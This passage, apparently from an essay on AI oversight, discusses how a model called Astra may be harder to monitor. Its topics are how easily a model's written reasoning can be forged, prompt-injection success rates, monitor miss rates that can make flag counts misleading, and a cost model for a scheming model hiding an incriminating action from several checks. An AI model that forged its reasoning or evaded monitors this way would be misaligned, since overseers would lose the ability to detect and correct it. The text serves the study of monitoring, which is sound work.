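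Researchers have proposed two other explanations. One is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write less to correct them. The other is that Astra's reported looped design lets it do more work without writing. If the first is right, every developer can expect the reasoning to become easier to forge as models improve. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

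A signal may also be easy to forge before anyone has tested whether it is. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning very well, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

A newer model can make some signals harder for an outsider to forge, even if it makes forging easier for a schemer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the share of planted instructions that failed to redirect the model rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Successful attacks therefore fell from 3.8% to 0.2%, which makes it harder for an outsider to forge an agent's statements by planting text.

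Relying on old error rates can also make a new model look safer than it is. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which is quite possible. But if the monitors missed 20% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. To compare the two models, OpenAI needs to estimate the monitors' miss rate separately for each.

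Which estimate to renew first depends on the combination rule. Suppose that with a new model, forging the written reasoning takes 1 unit instead of 2, and forging the record check takes 5 instead of 20. Under the original rule in the worked example, hiding an action with three incriminating readings then takes 2 units instead of 3. Under the one-way rule it takes 6 instead of 21, and the whole drop comes from the record check. A company with a one-way rule should therefore retest its record check first when it adopts a new model.
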